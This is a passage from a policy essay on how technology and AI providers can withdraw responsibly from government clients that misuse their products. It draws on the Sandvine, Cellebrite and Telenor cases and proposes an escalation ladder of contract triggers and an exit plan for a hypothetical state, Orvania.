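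In Amodei's defence, a shareholder without a board seat can't order a provider to supply a police force, and a provider that falls behind loses influence over how others behave. But an investor can have influence without a board seat if the company hopes for more money in the next round. Amodei acknowledged this soft power and expected accusations of hypocrisy. Every rival can also use the same reasoning, so companies end up doing what each says it would rather avoid. Seeking Gulf money did not stop Anthropic from publicly linking a Claude account to Emirati officials in September 2026, but closing one subscriber's account is much easier than refusing a request from a major investor.

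### Sandvine's withdrawal from non-democracies

Sandvine made deep packet inspection equipment, which examines internet traffic and can block or redirect it. In February 2024 the US government added the company to its Entity List, which restricts what a company can obtain under American export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024) attributes the listing to the use of Sandvine's products for mass web monitoring and censorship and for targeting activists and dissidents.

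Sandvine came under new ownership and changed its business model. That September it said in a statement, now on the website of its successor, AppLogic Networks, that it had left 32 countries and would leave 24 more, including all those that the Economist Intelligence Unit classed as non-democratic. It set end dates of 31 March 2025 for Egypt's government and 31 December 2025 for the other customers. Until then, Sandvine kept its contractual power to act against misuse, and it promised to leave without cutting off its customers' subscribers. It admitted that its earlier legal and technical responses to misuse had not been enough.

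The Commerce Department took Sandvine off the list on 21 October 2024, when the 24 exits were still under way. The company announced in January 2026 that it had completed them on schedule, about 22 months after the listing. The case suggests that the government of a foreign company's home country, or of the market it depends on most, can have leverage that the company's victims lack.

But the withdrawal did not end censorship in Egypt. In *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026), the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other groups wrote that Egypt was still blocking at least 630 websites, and asked for proof that Sandvine's equipment was no longer in use. AppLogic Networks (2026) replied that neither it nor Sandvine does business or owns hardware in Egypt. That does not settle whether the equipment is still in use, because equipment that Sandvine sold would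 belong to its customers.

Neither AppLogic nor the groups reported that the exit had disconnected ordinary subscribers. The groups complained that readers and news sites harmed before the exit had received no remedy. AppLogic had promised 1% of annual profits, or at least $25,000, to organisations that protect human rights, and said it had made its first donation to an unnamed global group. Each side also blamed the other for a cancelled meeting. A provider that leaves a country can't settle such disputes by issuing press releases, so it needs an outsider who can verify what remains.

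### Cellebrite's halt in Serbia

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces tools that unlock phones and copy their contents. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and the state security agency had used these tools against journalists and activists. Cellebrite (2024) promised on 16 December to investigate, and on 25 February 2025 it announced that it had stopped the use of its products by the "relevant customers", which it didn't name. The decision took ten weeks, which is fast for this industry.

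In April, Serbia's interior ministry bought more than 30 Cellebrite licences from a Belgrade reseller under a four-year contract it had signed earlier. *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia*, by the Serbian digital rights group SHARE Foundation, cites RFE/RL for this. Cellebrite's announced halt may have covered only some units, or the reseller may have got round it. Nobody outside the company could tell what the announcement had changed.

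Cellebrite has been less willing to act outside Serbia. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates surveillance, found traces of its tools on the phones of activists in Kenya and Jordan. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools*, reported that the company called these cases "incomparable" with Serbia and would not commit to investigating them. It may have good reasons, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it is just trying to keep customers.

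A government may still be able to use a product after its provider ends the contract. Cellebrite cancelled its Russian contracts in March 2021. According to Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite*, Russian authorities used its tools on the phone of the opposition activist Andrey Pivovarov that June, and a court later sentenced him to four years in prison. The cancellation stopped updates, but the devices could still work offline. Cellebrite replied that any such use was unauthorised and that its old hardware doesn't work on modern phones. Citizen Lab reports that Cellebrite is moving customers to subscriptions, so that a device stops working when its licence expires. In Hong Kong, resellers reportedly kept supplying the authorities and updating their tools after Cellebrite ended their access.

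None of these accounts identifies anyone harmed by the Serbian halt. If it had stopped all police use, it could have hampered investigations into ordinary crimes, which is a reason to let a client return once it has proper controls. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) proposed a suitable condition, that exports stop until Serbia has effective, independent oversight of surveillance.

### Telenor's sale in Myanmar

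Telenor, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million subscribers in Myanmar when the army seized power in February 2021. It announced the sale of its local business that July. Telenor later said that staying would have required it to activate equipment for intercepting calls, in breach of sanctions and its own standards. It thought a sale was the least harmful option, because hospitals, banks and subscribers would stay connected and staff would keep their jobs.

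Telenor had agreed to sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. The junta then insisted on a local partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, whose chairman had a history of business ties to the military, according to Reuters' reporting in Deccan Herald's *Telenor says sale of Myanmar unit gets final approval from junta*. Shwe Byain Phyu denied links to the army. According to an AFP report on SpaceWar, the local partner would eventually control 80% of the business, and Telenor received $50 million. The sale closed in March 2022, nearly 14 months after the coup.

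When a phone company is sold, the buyer acquires its records of who called whom. SOMO, a Dutch research group, complained on behalf of 474 organisations in Myanmar to Norway's National Contact Point for the OECD guidelines about Telenor's exit from the country. During mediation, Telenor and SOMO agreed that every option for a sale carried severe risks for customers and for Telenor's 734 local employees, and that the risks grew once the junta required local ownership. Telenor (2024) maintained that it was "de facto forced by the Junta" to leave.

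More than four years after the complaint, the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025) found that Telenor's due diligence had fallen short and that the company had systematically put its employees' safety ahead of the safety of other people at risk. Telenor could probably have done more for everyone if it had planned for a responsible exit when it entered Myanmar. The office recommended that Telenor help pay for a fund to protect people there from digital threats.

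Some of the worst alleged harm came before Telenor left Myanmar. The Open Society Justice Initiative supports a class action, *Justice and Accountability Initiative v. Telenor ASA*, filed in Norway in April 2026. The claimants allege that Telenor shared data on at least 1,253 phone numbers with the military while it was still operating in the country. According to the German broadcaster DW, they want €9,000 for each customer affected and allege that the data led to the execution of Phyo Zeya Thaw, a former lawmaker. The courts have not ruled on these claims. If they are true, leaving sooner might have protected some customers, though the way Telenor exited exposed others. Waiting for a perfect buyer would not have been safe either.

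### A ladder with triggers

Each of these companies decided under pressure what would make it leave. A provider can instead decide before signing, when it has the most leverage and no abuse to excuse. OpenAI says "sustained or systemic misalignment" could end a partnership, but a ministry can't tell from that phrase which act would make OpenAI withdraw the service. The contract's triggers for leaving should be events that an outsider can confirm.

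| Step | Trigger | What the provider does | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal demand | A breach that has hurt nobody, or a missed inspection | Sends written findings and allows 30 days for a remedy | An inspector confirms the remedy |
| 2. Freeze | The ministry misses the deadline, or a new law widens police access to its data | Adds no agencies, functions or new models | The ministry complies, or the law exempts the data |
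| 3. Narrow | The oversight body loses its independence, or a security agency gains control of records | Removes functions that store or search personal data | An independent body can inspect again |
| 4. Notice to leave | Another serious breach after step 3, or 90 days without any independent inspection | Starts the exit plan and keeps essential services running for up to six months | Only fresh vetting |
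| 5. Immediate end | Strong evidence that the client used the model to detain or attack critics | Cuts off the agency responsible that day and starts the exit plan for the others | Fresh vetting, and a remedy for the victims |

A provider can skip steps when the harm is severe. It should also count smaller breaches together, because a government that knows what triggers each step may stay just short of it. Three unresolved demands in one year could automatically lead to the next step. A fall in a country's democracy rating should prompt a review but should not be enough by itself to trigger a step.

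Executives will sometimes want to ignore a trigger, perhaps during an epidemic, and they should be able to if they publish the reason and set a date to reconsider. Without those conditions, the provider would abandon the ladder whenever a contract was large enough.

A provider can narrow a contract only if it built the product in separable parts. AppLogic now requires a separate licence for features that are easy to misuse, such as blocking and redirecting traffic, and another for unmasking subscribers' identities. An AI provider could also license document search, face matching and access to personal records separately.

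In Orvania, the commissioner's dismissal and the transfer of the notes both trigger step 3. The provider switches off note-writing and search, keeps the treatment guidelines available, and allows 90 days for an independent inspection. Nurses go back to writing notes by hand, which is a real loss, but the police get no new records through the assistant.

### Planning the exit

The Ethical Trading Initiative, a British alliance of companies, trade unions and charities, defines responsible disengagement as withdrawing in a way that identifies, prevents and mitigates the effects on people's rights. Its guidance concerns supply chains, but the definition suits a provider too. If Orvania refuses the inspection, the provider should already have a plan with these parts:

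1. **Terms agreed at the start.** The contract sets the notice period, who pays for the transition and who receives each kind of data. Telenor's case shows how few options remain if a company waits for a coup.
2. **Evidence first.** As with any enforcement step, the provider copies the logs abroad before it gives notice.
3. **Records for patients.** Each clinic receives its own notes in a format that works without the assistant. The provider then deletes its copies, except for logs that an investigation needs. It can't delete what the interior ministry already holds, so it tells the nurses' union what the police can now read.
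4. **Essential services.** The treatment guidelines remain available for six months, and nurses get a version to keep on their own devices. The provider helps the health ministry to move to another supplier for this function only.
5. **No forced sale.** Neither the provider nor the local software firm may transfer patient data or the contract to a buyer that the government has chosen. If the government insists, the provider closes the service and deletes the data it holds.
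6. **Safety for everyone exposed.** The plan covers the software firm's employees, nurses who reported searches and journalists who supplied evidence, as well as the provider's own staff. They need a way to report threats without revealing their names. Some of Telenor's former employees would not speak to its auditor because they feared identification.
7. **A real end to access.** The provider cancels every login and key, tells cloud companies and resellers in writing, and checks that they have complied. Any copy installed on the ministry's machines should have a licence that expires unless the provider renews it.
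8. **A public account.** The provider publishes what it has ended, when, and what remains in the country, and lets an independent auditor confirm it. The complaints channel stays open for several years, since victims may learn of a search only when a prosecutor produces the results in court.

The plan should also state how the provider could return. In Orvania, that might require a new, demonstrably independent commissioner with authority over the interior ministry's data centre. The provider would then vet the health ministry again from the beginning.
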